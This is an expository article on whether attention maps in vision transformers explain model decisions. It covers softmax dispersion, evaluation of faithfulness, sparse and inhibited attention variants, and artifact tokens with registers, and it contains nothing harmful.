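# Attention Weights as Explanations in Vision Transformers, and Why Raw Attention Maps Are Noisy

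## What is an attention map, and what would make it an explanation?

A vision transformer is a neural network that divides an image into square patches and passes information between them through successive layers, until a single vector contains enough information to identify what the image shows. At each exchange, the network computes how much each patch counts. These numbers are called attention weights. Since there is one per patch, researchers often display them over the image as a heat map and interpret the bright areas as the reason for the model's decision. The maps tend to be noisy. Every patch has some weight, and areas of empty background sometimes have a lot.

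Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer to translate English into German and French, and suggested that attention might, as a side benefit, make models easier to interpret. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, fed almost the same network image patches instead of words. Whether attention also makes image models easier to interpret depends on what the heat map shows and what counts as an explanation.

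### One image, from pixels to class

ViT-Base, the smallest of the three models that Dosovitskiy and colleagues described, can divide a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Fourteen patches fit along each side, which makes 196 in total. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, since every pixel has three colour values. The model multiplies this list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length (also 768 in ViT-Base), then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that encodes the patch's place in the grid. The result is a patch token. Without position embeddings, the model would have no information about how the patches were arranged, yet in one of the paper's tests removing them only lowered accuracy from about 64 to 61 per cent.

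The model adds a [CLS] token (for "classification") to the 196 patch tokens. This token starts as the same learned vector for every image and gathers information from the patches as it passes through the network. All 197 tokens pass through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms each token separately.

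In the attention step, the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another determine how well the two match, and the value is the content that the second token passes on. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

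where $d$ is the length of a query or key, 64 in ViT-Base. The product $QK^\top$ contains the dot product of every query with every key, so a large entry means a good match. The division by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps these numbers in a workable range. Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that if the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. They suspected that such large products would push the softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny and the model hardly learns.

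The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the sum over the row. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. All the weights are positive and each row sums to 1, which affects how noisy the map is. These attention weights form a 197 by 197 matrix. Row $i$ holds the weights token $i$ gives to every token, including itself. Multiplying the matrix by $V$ gives each token a sum of the values, weighted by its row.

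ViT-Base performs this computation 12 times in parallel in each layer. Each copy, called a head, has its own learned matrices, so different heads can match tokens by different criteria, which a single head would have to average together. The model concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. Twelve heads in 12 layers make 144 attention matrices with 38,809 entries each. A single photograph therefore produces about 5.6 million attention weights, while a heat map displays 196 numbers.

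The output of the attention step does not replace what a token held before. A residual connection adds the new content to the old, and a second one does the same around the MLP block:

$$z' = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')) + z'$$

Here $z$ stands for the tokens as they enter the layer, MSA for attention with all its heads, and LN for layer normalisation, which brings each vector to a standard scale. After the twelfth layer, the classifier turns the [CLS] vector into one score per class, for instance for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. In the fine-tuned models, this classifier is a single linear layer. Because it ignores the final patch tokens, the [CLS] row of the last layer's attention matrices is the last place where information from the patches can affect the scores, which is the main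 reason people look there.

Some vision transformers have no such row. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried classifying the average of the patch tokens, and it worked about as well once they changed the learning rate.

### From attention weights to a heat map

The usual recipe for a raw attention map, with the numbers for ViT-Base, runs as follows.

1. Run the image through the model and keep the 12 attention matrices of the last layer, one per head.
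2. Take the [CLS] token's row from each matrix, which gives 197 weights per head.
3. Drop the weight of the [CLS] token on itself, which leaves 196.
4. Average over the 12 heads.
5. Fold the 196 averages back into a 14 by 14 grid.
6. Enlarge the grid to 224 by 224 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring values.
7. Subtract the smallest value and divide by the range (min-max rescaling), so that the map runs from 0 to 1, then colour it and lay it over the photograph.

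Papers differ in the details. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, use "raw attention" for the map of the layer nearest the output, which they confusingly number block 1. *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (2024) averages the heads, enlarges the map bilinearly and applies min-max scaling, but uses weights from all layers. *Prior Knowledge-Guided Attention in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2022) drops the [CLS] token's weight on itself, keeps the heads separate and enlarges by nearest-neighbour interpolation, so the patches stay visible as squares. The squares are less attractive but arguably represent the data more faithfully, because a smooth map of 50,176 pixels still contains only 196 measurements, and any contour finer than a patch comes from the interpolation. Averaging and rescaling also affect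 how noisy a map looks.

The term "attention map" also has several other meanings, which is a bigger source of confusion. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced DINO, a method of training without labels, shows the last layer's [CLS] weights separately for each head. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) also extracts one map per head. The survey *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) describes an average over heads, but its formula uses query-key dot products without a softmax, so the scores could be negative. *Teaching Matters* (2022), a comparison of training methods, reports the "best" head in each layer and also tries averaging the patch tokens' maps instead of using the [CLS] token's map.

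A claim that attention maps are good or bad explanations means little unless it specifies the model, the layer, how the heads are treated, and the token whose row is shown. For example, in the original Vision Transformer paper, Dosovitskiy and colleagues wrote that the model attends to image regions that are "semantically relevant for classification", and printed example maps in support. They made those maps from ViT-Large using attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of all layers together. Their remark is therefore not evidence about the last layer of ViT-Base, let alone about one of its heads.

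### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models, separates two standards for explanations that people tend to confuse. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. For images, being plausible mostly means agreeing with what people consider relevant. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

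Suppose a model has learned to recognise boats from photographs in which nearly every boat floats on water, and has come to rely on the water. A faithful heat map would cover the water and so expose this shortcut, though most people would call the map wrong. If the map covered the hull instead, it would look right but misrepresent the model, and someone who saw only that map would trust the classifier until it failed to recognise a boat on a trailer. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of heat-map methods (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), makes the general point that a faithful map can reveal a shortcut that people do not want.

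It is also easy to produce explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then supplies reasons for another model's decisions. The reasons sound human because the generator imitates humans, but nothing guarantees that they reflect what the model did. The paper suggests that such an explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it.

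*There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025), however, holds that plausibility matters as much as faithfulness, and that a map that is not strictly faithful may still be useful to the person looking at it. That seems fair as a point about usability, since people can't act on a map they don't understand. But an unfaithful map that highlights the hull gives the wrong reason for why the model called the picture a boat, and its plausibility makes the error harder to notice.

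### Comparing maps with people

Plausibility tests are simpler. People have already outlined the main object in many photographs, and the experimenter checks how well the heat map fits inside the outline. Chefer and colleagues did this with 4,276 annotated ImageNet images from 445 categories, turning each map into a yes-or-no mask by keeping every pixel above the map's mean. One of their measures was intersection over union, which is the area the mask and the object share divided by the total area they cover together. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. Experimenters can choose a different cut-off. *Teaching Matters* keeps 60 per cent of the total attention, which means about 60 per cent of the patches on a nearly flat map but perhaps only a handful on a sharply peaked one. The pointing game is a cruder test that checks only whether the brightest point of the map lies on the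 object.

A model's heat map can also be compared with human gaze. Ayyar and colleagues used, among other data, 284 photographs of Mexican buildings for which earlier researchers had recorded where people looked while trying to identify the architectural style. The experimenter turns the recordings into a density map, which is bright where many gazes rested, and computes its correlation with the heat map. Gaze is arguably closer to a reason than an outline is, because people look at the parts of the building that help them with the task and skip the rest.

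Neither comparison involves the model's output. The map of the water would score badly on both tests however accurate it was, and the map of the hull would score well. Outlines have a second problem, which Chefer and colleagues acknowledge. It is unclear whether a good explanation should cover the whole object or only the few places that determine the decision. A map that marks only the mast and the bow may explain the model very well and still overlap little with the boat.

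### Removing patches and watching the output

Nobody can directly inspect "how the model actually reached its output", so tests of faithfulness measure something narrower, which is what the output depends on. In the deletion test, the experimenter removes patches or pixels in order of their heat map score, highest first, and records the probability that the model gives to its original class as the image disappears. If the map is faithful, the probability should collapse early, so a small area under the curve is good. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so the probability should rise quickly and a large area is good. For the boat model, deleting patches in the order given by the map of the water should lower the probability almost at once, while using the map of the hull should barely change it until the removal reaches the water.

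Chefer and colleagues ran a version of this on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They masked pixels in two separate runs, one starting with the most relevant and the other with the least relevant, and measured the model's accuracy with 10 to 90 per cent of the pixels masked. With a good map, accuracy should stay high through much of the second run, because the pixels masked first do not matter.

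These tests use only the order of the scores. Two maps that rank the patches identically get identical results, even if one is almost flat and the other has a few sharp peaks, although a viewer would take quite different messages from them. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, object to this, and also to the fact that removal is cumulative: the lowest-ranked tenth of the image goes only after the other nine tenths have gone, so the test never measures what that tenth does by itself. Their alternative, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), splits the pixels into equal groups by rank, removes each group alone, and compares the groups in pairs:

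$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \pm\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} |s_i - s_j|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the total score of group $i$, with the groups in order from highest to lowest. The sign is plus if removing the higher-scoring group lowers the model's confidence at least as much as removing the other, and minus otherwise. Suppose three groups have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and removing each one lowers the model's confidence by 20, 40 and 5 points respectively. The first two groups are in the wrong order, so that pair contributes −0.3. The other two pairs contribute 0.5 and 0.2, so $F$ is 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1.

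Wu and colleagues found that SaCo's results correlate only weakly with those of four established removal measures (0.18 to 0.22), while the established measures correlate with one another at about 0.48. They also report that the established measures did poorly at distinguishing advanced explanation methods from random maps. The low correlations do not show which measure is right, but they do mean that whether a map counts as faithful depends partly on the test used.

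Like all the others, SaCo has the weakness that it must replace the removed pixels with something. Wu and colleagues use the mean value of the image, which leaves flat rectangles in the picture. The model was trained on whole photographs, so the curve does not distinguish a fall in confidence caused by losing evidence the model was using from one caused by a picture unlike anything in its training.

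The fill used to replace removed patches can also affect the result. A blurred sea is still blue, so an insertion test that starts from a blurred image includes some of the boat model's evidence before any patch is restored. Removing exactly the hull's patches leaves a roughly hull-shaped hole, which may itself be a clue. Because a transformer accepts sequences of any length, an experimenter could drop the patch tokens instead of filling them, but a model always trained with 196 patches has not been trained on inputs with 100, just as it has not been trained on grey squares.

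Comparing two maps under the same filling helps, but deleting the patches each map scores highest can still damage the image in different ways. A noisy map's highest scores are scattered across the image, so deleting those patches leaves many small holes, whereas deleting the top patches of a smooth map leaves one large hole. The model may tolerate one kind of damage better than the other for reasons unrelated to which patches it relied on.

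## Why does every patch receive some attention?

Every patch in an attention map has some weight because the softmax never outputs a zero. Chung and Laletin (2026), in *Regularizing Attention Scores with Bootstrapping*, point out that attention scores are almost always above zero, which makes the maps noisy, diffuse and hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, describes the same problem in transformers generally. Much of this noise comes from the softmax itself, and several groups have tried to remove it by changing the attention step.

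### One relevant patch among 196

A logit is a number that enters the softmax, here the scaled query-key product. Since $e$ raised to any power is positive, every attention weight is positive too. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a weight rounds to exactly zero only when its logit is roughly 100 or more below the highest one.

The weights in a row also sum to 1. In ViT-Base, the [CLS] token's row covers 197 tokens, so the average weight is 1/197 for every image. If the [CLS] token has weight $w$ on itself, the patches average $(1-w)/196$, or about 0.005 when $w$ is small. The total is the same for a photograph of a boat and for random static, which matters when statisticians use static as a baseline.

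Suppose that one patch is relevant and its logit is 5 higher than those of the other 195, which are all equal. (This leaves out the [CLS] token's weight on itself.) The relevant patch then gets $e^5 \approx 148$ times as much weight as any other patch, but its share of the total is only 148/(148 + 195), or 0.43. The irrelevant patches get about 0.003 each, which adds up to 0.57.

With $n$ patches and a lead of $a$, the relevant patch's weight is

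$$\frac{e^a}{e^a + n - 1}$$

Chung and Laletin use patches of 8 by 8 pixels, which would divide a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 784 patches. The same lead of 5 then gives a weight of only 0.16.

| Lead in logit | Weight among 196 patches | Weight among 784 patches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 7.5 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

To hold 90 per cent of the weight, the relevant patch needs a lead of about 7.5 over the others among 196 patches, and 8.9 among 784. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of patches, so a model can learn to focus sharply if doing so lowers its training loss. However, it must learn to produce large differences between dot products. ViT-Base divides its dot products by 8, so a lead of 7.5 requires a difference of 60 before scaling.

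Real maps are speckled, whereas this example would produce one bright square on an even background. The speckle arises because the softmax magnifies small differences between the logits of irrelevant patches. A patch whose logit is 1 higher than its neighbour's gets 2.7 times the weight. Suppose the irrelevant logits are drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the spread that Vaswani and colleagues' scaling gives for unrelated queries and keys. The highest of 195 such logits will typically be about 2.7 above the mean, which gives that patch around nine times the average background weight. The relevant patch, with a logit 5 above the same mean, then gets a weight of about 0.32 instead of 0.43.

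### What happens as the number of patches grows

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved a general version of this result. Suppose that every logit lies between two fixed limits, and call the distance between them $\delta$. The softmax may also divide the logits by a temperature $\theta$, which is 1 in a standard transformer. The largest possible numerator is then $e^{\delta/\theta}$ times the smallest possible term in the denominator, and the denominator has $n$ terms. Each weight $\alpha$ therefore satisfies

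$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta/\theta} \;\le\; \alpha \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}e^{\delta/\theta}$$

As $n$ grows and $\delta$ stays the same, both limits shrink towards zero. Veličković and colleagues call this dispersion.

Their main theorem shows that the logits in a transformer stay within fixed limits if the input tokens come from a finite set of possible values, every layer is a continuous function, each attention head covers all the tokens, and the temperature is above zero. In the proof, the finite set of inputs fits inside a bounded region, and a continuous layer maps that region to another bounded region. Attention only takes weighted averages, which cannot leave the region. The queries and keys are therefore bounded, and so are their dot products.

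The finite-input assumption was made for language models, but it also holds for digital images. A patch has 768 colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible patches is enormous but finite.

The theorem is less useful for explaining a particular heat map. It describes what happens to a fixed model as the number of tokens increases without limit, while ViT-Base normally has 196 patches in both training and use. With a large enough $\delta$, one of those patches could hold nearly all the weight. The theorem is more relevant when someone runs a trained model on images larger than those used in training. A model trained from the start on 784 patches could learn larger leads.

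Veličković and colleagues measured $\delta$ in Gemma 2B and 7B, two Google language models, on a computer program of about 4,000 tokens. The average over all heads was 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. At 5.7, no token among 4,000 could hold more than about 0.07 of the weight, while the limit among 196 patches would be about 0.6. Some heads had a much larger $\delta$, up to 14.8 in the smaller model, which is enough to put almost all the weight on one token even among 4,000. The researchers suggest that $\delta$ stays moderate partly because the training signal for pushing irrelevant logits further down fades once the softmax is fairly sharp.

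Dispersion also reduces accuracy. Veličković and colleagues trained a small model with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The model was right 98.6 per cent of the time with 16 items, 81.3 per cent with 256 and 12.4 per cent with 16,384. Lowering the temperature when the weights were too even raised the last figure only to 14.0 per cent.

### Averaging and rescaling

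Averaging over the heads can hide a sharp one. Suppose that one of 12 heads puts 0.9 of its weight on a single patch while the other 11 spread theirs evenly over all 196. The average for that patch is

$$\frac{0.9 + 11 \times \frac{1}{196}}{12} \approx 0.08$$

This patch has about 1,750 times the weight of any other patch in the sharp head, but about 17 times the weight of any other in the average.

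Averaging across heads can also change which patch ranks highest. If one head puts 0.3 on the boat's hull and the other 11 each put 0.1 on the same patch of sky, the hull averages about 0.03 and the sky about 0.09. These averages are accurate, but they don't show which heads mattered to the classifier. Each head's output passes through its own part of a learned matrix, so the heads can contribute unequally.

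*Interpretability-Aware Vision Transformer* (Qiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds a second attention module with a single head and displays that head's weights instead of an average over several heads. The module takes the patch tokens as input and is trained to reproduce the predictions that the main classifier makes from the [CLS] token. The new head still uses a softmax, so every patch still gets some weight. Training also pulls the head's weights towards the average over the last layer's heads, so averaging still influences the map. Strictly, the map explains the added module, which may reach the same answers as the main classifier in a different way.

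Min-max rescaling, the last numerical step in the usual recipe, causes a different problem by removing any information about how large the differences were. When the relevant patch again has a lead of 5, its weight is 0.43 and the others have 0.003 each, so the rescaled map has one patch at 1 and 195 at 0. With a lead of only 0.05, the weights are nearly equal, at 0.0054 and 0.0051, but the rescaled map is exactly the same. A reader can't tell from the map whether the model gives the hull far more attention than the sky or only slightly more.

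Rescaling can also hide real differences. If one patch has a weight of 0.43, patches with weights of 0.006 and 0.003 both look nearly black, although the first has twice the weight of the second. This happens when an artifact token, a background patch token with an unusually large norm, receives much of the attention. A colour bar marked in multiples of the average weight would be easy to add and would address both problems, because it would show readers whether "bright" means 80 times the average or 1.05 times.

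### Replacing the softmax

The simplest way to get real zeros is to use a function that can produce them. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed one that chooses the list of non-negative weights summing to 1 that lies closest to the list of logits $z$:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(z) = \arg\min_{p} \lVert p - z \rVert^2$$

This means subtracting a threshold $\tau$ from every logit and setting any negative results to zero, with $\tau$ chosen so that the resulting weights sum to 1.

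For logits of 1, 0.5 and −1, if only the first two get nonzero weight, then $(1 - \tau) + (0.5 - \tau) = 1$, so the threshold $\tau$ is 0.25. The first two weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the third is exactly 0 because its logit is below the threshold. Softmax would give 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08.

With sparsemax, a patch takes all the weight if its logit is at least 1 higher than every other patch's, however many patches there are. With softmax, it needs a lead of 7.5 to get 90 per cent of the weight among 196 patches. But sparsemax gives zeros only when the logits are far enough apart. If the relevant patch leads 195 equal patches by only 0.5, it gets about 0.50 and each of the others gets about 0.0026, so every patch still receives some attention.

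Martins and Astudillo tested sparsemax in a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The network had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. It reached 82.20 per cent accuracy with sparsemax and 82.08 with softmax, so giving some words zero weight did not reduce accuracy. They also called the resulting word selection more interpretable, but supported this with only four example sentences.

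Differential attention, which Ye and colleagues introduced in a language model called the *Differential Transformer*, keeps the softmax but computes two maps in each head from separate queries and keys. It subtracts a multiple of the second map from the first to cancel noise common to both. Suppose the first map has the familiar weights of 0.43 for the relevant patch and 0.003 for each background patch, and the second spreads its weight evenly over all patches. Subtracting half of the second map leaves the relevant patch at about 0.43 but reduces each background patch to about 0.0004. Subtracting 0.8 of it makes the background weights negative, so a heat map needs a rule for displaying them.

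Veličković and colleagues doubt that this escapes dispersion, because the subtraction happens after each softmax has spread its weight. The bounds support their doubt, since if both sets of weights shrink towards zero as the number of tokens grows, any fixed combination of the two does too. The subtraction can still improve the contrast between relevant and irrelevant patches, which may be enough for a heat map.

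### Inhibited attention

van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, published in July 2026, built a variant for vision transformers that needs no second set of queries and keys. It computes the usual softmax and also a "softmin", which applies the softmax to the same logits with their signs reversed and so gives the most weight to the worst matches. The model subtracts $\alpha$ times the softmin from the softmax, replaces anything below $10^{-10}$ with that value, and divides by the total so that the row sums to 1 again. It learns $\alpha$ during training, starting from 1.

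In the example of one patch with a lead of 5, the softmin gives each background patch about 0.005, more than the 0.003 it has from the softmax. With $\alpha$ at 1, every background patch therefore drops to the minimum, and the relevant patch gets practically all the weight instead of 0.43. The background weights are still positive, but $10^{-10}$ is invisible on a heat map. If all the logits are equal, however, the weights are as even as before, since the row must still sum to 1.

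van der Wal and colleagues trained ViT-S/16, a smaller vision transformer, with standard, differential and inhibited attention. They then measured how much of each heat map fell inside the outlined object in about 12,500 images. When they kept only the brightest parts of the maps, the share on the object was more than 25 percentage points higher with inhibited attention than with standard attention, and about 5 points higher than with differential attention.

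These were not raw attention maps. The team used CheferCam, Chefer and colleagues' explanation method, because they considered it more accurate. And overlap with an outlined object measures plausibility, so a higher share doesn't by itself mean that the maps are more faithful. The team also tested what the models could do, which is better evidence of whether they had stopped relying on the background:

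| Test | Standard | Differential | Inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 78.9 | 79.1 | 79.0 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions (%) | 39.4 | 39.2 | 40.4 |
| Accuracy lost when images carry a watermark (points) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| Accuracy on waterbirds pictured on land (%) | 81.6 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| Object detection score | 38.2 | 37.7 | 38.6 |
| Object detection score with unnatural backgrounds | 37.5 | 37.7 | 38.6 |

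Inhibited attention does better than standard attention on every row, and the gains on waterbirds and unnatural backgrounds are consistent with a model that relies less on scenery. But the maps improved by 25 points, while the behaviour improved by only one or two. If the standard model had relied on the background as heavily as its maps suggested, removing that reliance should arguably have made a larger difference. The two kinds of number aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason to be careful about treating the improved maps as proof that the model improved equally.

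The paper also reports a finding that complicates its initial complaint that standard attention spreads over the background. In the last layer of the standard model, the logits were widely spread, which made the softmax concentrate its weight on a few tokens. Inhibited attention narrowed the range of logits and produced more balanced weights. In that layer, the standard model's problem therefore seems to have been that its attention was concentrated, often in the wrong place, rather than diffuse.

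### Does sparser attention explain better?

A map with fewer bright patches is easier to read, but not necessarily a better account of the model. Most of the direct evidence on this comes from language models, where researchers have tested words instead of patches.

*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) treats an explanation as a message. A classifier labels a text, an explainer passes on a few words from it, and a "layperson", either a simple model or a human, guesses the label from those words alone. The paper compares explainers that pass on the words with the highest attention, computed with softmax, sparsemax, or a compromise between them called 1.5-entmax.

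With the simple model as the layperson, 1.5-entmax led to slightly more accurate guesses than the softmax on all five datasets. The largest gain was from 71.0 to 73.4 per cent, and most were below one percentage point. Sparsemax did better than the softmax on three datasets and worse on two. Human laypeople did no better with sparse attention when the number of words stayed the same. On film reviews, they guessed correctly 88 per cent of the time with words selected by the softmax or sparsemax, and 86 per cent with words selected by 1.5-entmax. The benefit of sparsity was therefore small at best, and it lay in how informative the selected words were to a reader, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

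Treviso and Martins also argued that sparse attention is more faithful by construction, since a word with zero weight contributes nothing at that step. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) dispute this in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*. By the time attention is applied, the model has replaced each word with an internal vector that also contains information from the words around it. A weight of zero removes that vector, but the word's information may still get through in its neighbours' vectors. The same is true of patch tokens in ViT-Base, which have exchanged information in 11 layers before they reach the last one.

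Meister and colleagues measured how evenly the input words influenced each internal vector, on a scale from 0, where a single word has all the influence, to 1, where all words have equal influence. On film reviews, a recurrent network scored 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax, while a transformer scored 0.76 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. The vectors that sparse attention selected were therefore still mixtures of many words.

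They then used a version of sparsemax with adjustable sparsity and compared the attention weights with two other estimates of each word's importance. One used gradients, which show how strongly the output responds to small changes in a word's vector. The other removed each word in turn and recorded how much the prediction changed. As attention became sparser, it agreed less with these estimates. They suggest this happens because a model with sparse attention moves information into the vectors that still receive attention.

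One of the paper's supporting results is hard to interpret. The paper concludes that sparser attention goes with importance being spread more evenly over the words, but it reports negative correlations between sparsity and evenness, which would normally mean the reverse. The falling agreement doesn't depend on this result, but it has its own weakness because, as the paper acknowledges, gradients and word removal are not a ground truth either.

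Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, reached a more favourable conclusion by making attention sparse throughout the network. They took trained language models and gave every connection between two tokens a gate that is either open or closed:

$$\left[A \odot \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\right]V$$

Each entry of $A$ is 0 or 1, and multiplying an attention weight by it either removes the weight or leaves it unchanged. Further training sets as many entries to 0 as possible while keeping the model's prediction error below a fixed limit. The remaining weights are not rescaled, so a row no longer has to sum to 1, and a token can gather nothing if there is nothing useful to gather, which sparsemax and inhibited attention don't allow.

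The results suggest that most attention is dispensable. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, needed only 0.22 per cent of its connections, and its prediction loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B, a larger open model, needed 0.44 per cent, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

Draye and colleagues also switched off components and watched the output to look for the smallest set that accounts for 90 per cent of a model's preference for the right answer. In a task where GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, the original model needed 61 attention heads and the sparse one 9. In other tasks, such as repeating a person's name from earlier in a sentence, sparse versions of GPT-2 and OLMo-7B needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections than the originals.

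The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Meister and colleagues made attention sparse at one point, after the network had already mixed the words, so information could take another route. Draye and colleagues removed connections in every layer, which leaves far fewer routes, and they traced the whole path through the network instead of reading a single set of weights. That would mean sparsity can help someone trace the whole computation but does little to improve a heat map of the last layer. Neither study tested this on images.

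The favourable result is less helpful for explaining a model already in use, because the approach requires further training, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists as a drawback. Apart from the expense, the retrained GPT-2 may make its predictions differently from the original, even though it predicts about as well. Finding the 9 heads that the sparse model uses to copy letters helps explain that model, but the original uses 61 heads for the same task.

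## Why do some background patches receive a great deal of attention?

The softmax explains the thin layer of weight across the whole image, but the few patches of empty sky that can look brighter than the boat come from artifact tokens. These are patch tokens with an unusually large norm (the length of the token's vector). *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of them.

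The problem came to light through LOST, a method that finds objects in photographs without labels by comparing patches. LOST worked well with DINO but poorly with its successor, DINOv2, even though DINOv2 did very well on other tasks. DINOv2's attention maps had sharp peaks in the background, as did those of DeiT-III, a model trained on labelled images, and OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. DINO, whose clean maps had made attention maps popular, was the exception.

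### Where artifact tokens appear

In DINOv2-g, the largest version of DINOv2, most patch tokens have an output norm below 100, but 2.37 per cent have one above 150. That is about six tokens in an image of 256 patches. The large norms emerge around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. Darcet and colleagues examined six sizes of DINOv2 and found them only in the three largest.

Darcet and colleagues also compared each patch with its four neighbours before any attention step. The patches that later became artifacts were unusually similar to their neighbours. A square of blue sky surrounded by more blue sky adds almost no information, so the model loses little by overwriting it. Artifacts were also more common near the edges of the image, where photographs tend to show background. They appeared in every head of the last layer, though more strongly in some, so switching heads doesn't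 remove them.

### What artifact tokens contain

Darcet and colleagues trained linear models, called probes, on single tokens from DINOv2-g to find out what information the tokens held. One probe predicted the token's position in the image. Others classified the whole image from one randomly chosen patch token.

| Task | Normal token | Artifact token | [CLS] token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the image (% correct) | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
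| Type of aircraft (% correct) | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Type of car (% correct) | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| ImageNet class (% correct) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |

Artifact tokens had also lost much of their local information, so they were worse for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch. Yet a classifier given only a token from a patch of plain sky could identify the aircraft elsewhere in the picture almost as well as one given the [CLS] token. The information about the aircraft must have come from other patches. Darcet and colleagues inferred that large, well-trained models find redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

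The evidence for storage is strong on aircraft and cars but much weaker on ImageNet, where the advantage is only three points. A probe also shows only that a token contains some information, which the rest of the network may not use.

### Giving the model spare tokens

If the model needs somewhere to do this work, it could use tokens that don't belong to any patch. Darcet and colleagues therefore added registers, extra tokens with learned starting values and no image content. Registers pass through every layer alongside the patch tokens, and the model discards them at the end. Four registers add less than 2 per cent to the computation.

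After retraining with registers, none of the three models had patch tokens with outlying norms. In DINOv2, the registers had the large norms instead. They also seemed to hold the information that the artifact tokens had held. In a version with a single register, a probe on it identified aircraft 71.1 per cent of the time, compared with 73.3 per cent for artifact tokens in the version without registers.

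On VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs with marked objects, registers also raised the share of images in which LOST located an object correctly, from 35.3 to 55.4 per cent with DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 per cent with DeiT-III. With OpenCLIP, the share fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1 per cent. Even with registers, DINOv2 remained below the 61.9 per cent that earlier researchers had reported for DINO.

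The OpenCLIP result may have arisen because LOST used that model's value vectors, the content that attention passes on. Artifacts were plainly visible in the queries and keys but not in the values, even without registers. Darcet and colleagues suggested that the matrix producing the values maps the outlying part of the token to zero. If so, an artifact token can attract a great deal of attention, and stand out in a heat map, while passing on little or nothing of what makes it unusual.

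### Moving the artifacts

Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, and it produces a different model from the one that needed explaining. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found a way to move the artifacts without training. They measured the largest patch norm after each step of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and saw it jump after the MLP block of layer 6. The same patches then received heavy attention. Fewer than 10 neurons (individual units in the MLP block) were consistently very active on those patches. DINOv2-L showed the same pattern at layer 17, with fewer than 25 neurons.

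Jiang and colleagues then took each of these "register neurons", copied its highest activation to a patch of their choice, and set its activation everywhere else to zero. The large norm and the attention moved to the chosen patch. They could arrange the artifacts in the shape of a heart. Randomly chosen neurons had no such effect, even with equally high activations.

The same procedure can move the artifacts out of the image. Jiang and colleagues added one untrained token, filled with zeros, and moved the activations there. With DINOv2-L, LOST's score on VOC 2007 rose from 32.2 to 53.8 per cent, close to the 56.2 per cent for a version trained with registers. With OpenCLIP, it barely changed, and the model's accuracy at matching ImageNet photographs to class names without further training stayed at 71.3 per cent.

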